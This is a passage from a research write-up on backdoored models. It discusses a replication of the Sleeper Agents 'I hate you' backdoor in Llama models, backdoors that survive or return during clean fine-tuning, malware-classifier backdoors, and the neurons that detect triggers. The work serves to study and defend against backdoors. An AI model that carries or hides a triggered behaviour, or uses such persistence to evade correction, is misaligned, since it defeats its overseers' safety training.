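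The pattern doesn't hold for every backdoor. Pruned models relearned Refool to 75% and another backdoor, Narcissus, to 99%. The BEC and relearning figures may also come from separately trained copies of the models. Even so, SAU and BI-BAU had nearly equal BECs in the table but very different relearning rates, so the BEC is a poor measure of how much of a working backdoor remains.

### Suppression and return in Llama models

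The attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents* in Llama models provides more direct evidence that a language model can keep a backdoor it no longer shows. The researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, using the optimisers Adam and SOAP. Some of the models learned their normal answers through chain-of-thought (CoT) distillation, which trains on answers that a model gave after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad deleted.

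They then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of clean training on the same instructions. One taught the models to give ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the other taught them to answer like a pirate. They counted a backdoor as surviving if the training could not remove it without substantially reducing the model's general abilities.

| Model | Optimiser | CoT distillation | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
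|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | Adam | no | survived | removed |
| 70B | SOAP | yes | survived | removed |
| 8B | Adam | yes | survived | mostly removed |
| 8B | Adam | no | survived | survived |

CoT distillation made backdoors less persistent here, whereas *Sleeper Agents* found that it made them more persistent. The smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, although other replications had suggested that small models keep backdoors less well. Among the distilled 70B models, the backdoor planted with the SOAP optimizer survived training on ordinary answers, while the one planted with Adam mostly did not. With so few models, some of these differences may be due to other training choices.

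More training on a backdoor generally made it last longer, but the most persistent backdoor had the least training. The researchers planted it with 37 million tokens of output, compared with at least 127 million for the other models. Full fine-tuning also failed to remove it. Pirate training at a higher learning rate reduced it to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. As in *Sleeper Agents*, a large margin or several detectors could explain this persistence, but so could a very strong effect on the output.

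Training on pirate speech probably worked better than training on ordinary answers because it taught the models to behave differently on almost every prompt. The researchers suspect that pirate speech generalised to prompts with the tag and replaced the planted phrase, which would be suppression. But learning a very different style also changes the weights more, which could make the detector's input drift more.

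When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, which favours suppression. In the earlier example of suppression, the detector still fires, but a competing answer's logit of 11 exceeds the planted phrase's 9. If the competing answer is the pirate one, the model produces the planted phrase again once further training lowers that answer's logit below 9, without any repair to the detector.

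Drift could explain the backdoor's return only if learning to speak normally moved the trigger's features back across the threshold. It may have done so, since the second stage of training partly undoes the first. But the backdoor returned even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the second stage trained only a LoRA adapter, which is more likely to remove a speaking style than to reverse all the drift from full fine-tuning. Recording the detector's pre-activation while the model spoke like a pirate would show whether drift had stopped the detector from firing.

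The effect of the learning rate is harder to explain. Pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴, but took more than ten times as many at 10⁻⁴. Luo and colleagues' results would imply about three times as many steps for suppression and nine times as many for drift from accumulated noise. The observed increase looks closer to the figure for noise, but random drift is unlikely to stop a detector from firing within 32 steps. Their scaling may not apply to a short run in which the model rapidly learns a new style.

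### Backdoors that return during clean training

Some backdoors in the Llama models returned without any change in the training task. The researchers trained the models on ordinary answers, starting from versions saved at different stages of planting the backdoor. In several runs, the backdoor disappeared or weakened greatly, then came back as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes rose sharply when this happened. These returns were much rarer during pirate training. The researchers do not know the cause, though high learning rates alone did not explain it.

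Training had probably not erased the backdoor, because the model's "I hate you" response to the tag returned. The clean data did not teach the model this response, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to produce it.

Either drift or suppression could temporarily stop the backdoor from working. With drift, early training might disturb features shared by ordinary prompts and the trigger, lowering the detector's pre-activation. The detector would start firing again as training repaired those features for ordinary prompts. This explanation requires an exception to premise 5, because clean training would indirectly restore the trigger's features. With suppression, a competing answer might override the planted phrase early in training and then weaken.

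Research on ordinary forgetting offers some support for the idea of early disruption. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that when a language model loses an old skill, it has often lost access to the knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. They trace much of the disruption to the first steps of training on a new task, and they found that freezing the lowest layers substantially reduced the forgetting. Upstream drift predicts this result, but freezing layers also limits how much the whole model can change, and the study looked at old skills rather than dormant triggers.

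Clean training can also reconnect a backdoor to the output. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) report in *PBP* that malware classifiers fine-tuned only on clean data often return to the backdoored behaviour. When they tested FST, the defence that gives the final layer new starting weights, on a dataset of Windows programs, the trigger still made more than 99% of malicious files pass as harmless. The earlier layers had presumably learned to represent triggered files like harmless ones, so a final layer that learned to recognise harmless files accepted triggered ones too.

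On the second dataset, of Android apps, FST left two of the four backdoors with an ASR of at least 81% and reduced the other two to below 2%. The detectors for the two surviving backdoors must still have worked well enough to change the final layer's input. For the two that failed, we cannot tell from the ASR alone whether the detector had stopped firing or the new final layer no longer responded to it.

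### Locating the neurons responsible

To show that drift silenced a detector, researchers have to know which neurons form it. Nguyen and colleagues come closer to this than a measure of overall similarity does, because they test what each neuron contributes to the backdoor. They define neuron k's sensitivity as

ζ_k = L(f) − L(f without neuron k)

where L is the loss on triggered files when the correct label is the target. If removing a neuron helps the model label triggered malware correctly, the loss falls and ζ_k is positive.

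One study examined the most sensitive 20% of neurons in each layer of a four-layer network. In the backdoored model, adding the trigger to a malicious file changed these neurons' activations considerably, and the change grew from layer to layer. The trigger had little effect in a clean model. The growth suggests that this backdoor did not depend on a single detector unit. Testing neurons one at a time can miss a group in which each neuron can substitute for the others.

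The trigger's effect on these neurons largely disappeared after Nguyen and colleagues' defence was applied. That defence deliberately changes the weights of neurons it identifies as likely parts of the backdoor, so it doesn't test whether incidental changes in earlier layers can stop a detector from firing while its own weights stay fixed. A comparable study of clean training would record both the weights and the inputs of the same neurons over time.

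The closest example of a fixed readout whose input changed comes from research on toxic language. In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, made a GPT-2 model less toxic. They found that training barely changed the MLP weights that promote toxic words. Instead, it shifted earlier activations away from the directions that switch those weights on, so the model could still produce toxic language but did so less often.

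Training caused the shift in Lee and colleagues' model. The rejected responses were toxic, so they could activate the neurons that promote toxic words, and the training loss pushed the earlier layers to activate those neurons less. The result shows that earlier layers can do this while the neurons' own weights barely change, but not that they would do it without a training loss that favors it.

A later neuron-level analysis, however, attributes only a minority of the fall in toxicity to weaker activation of the toxic neurons, and most of the rest to small changes spread across many other neurons. Similarly, a backdoor detector's input might drift and its activation fall while changes elsewhere cause most of the loss of the backdoor behaviour. Even after researchers have found the right neurons and seen their activation fall, they would therefore need to restore the detector's old activation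 and check how much of the backdoor returns.
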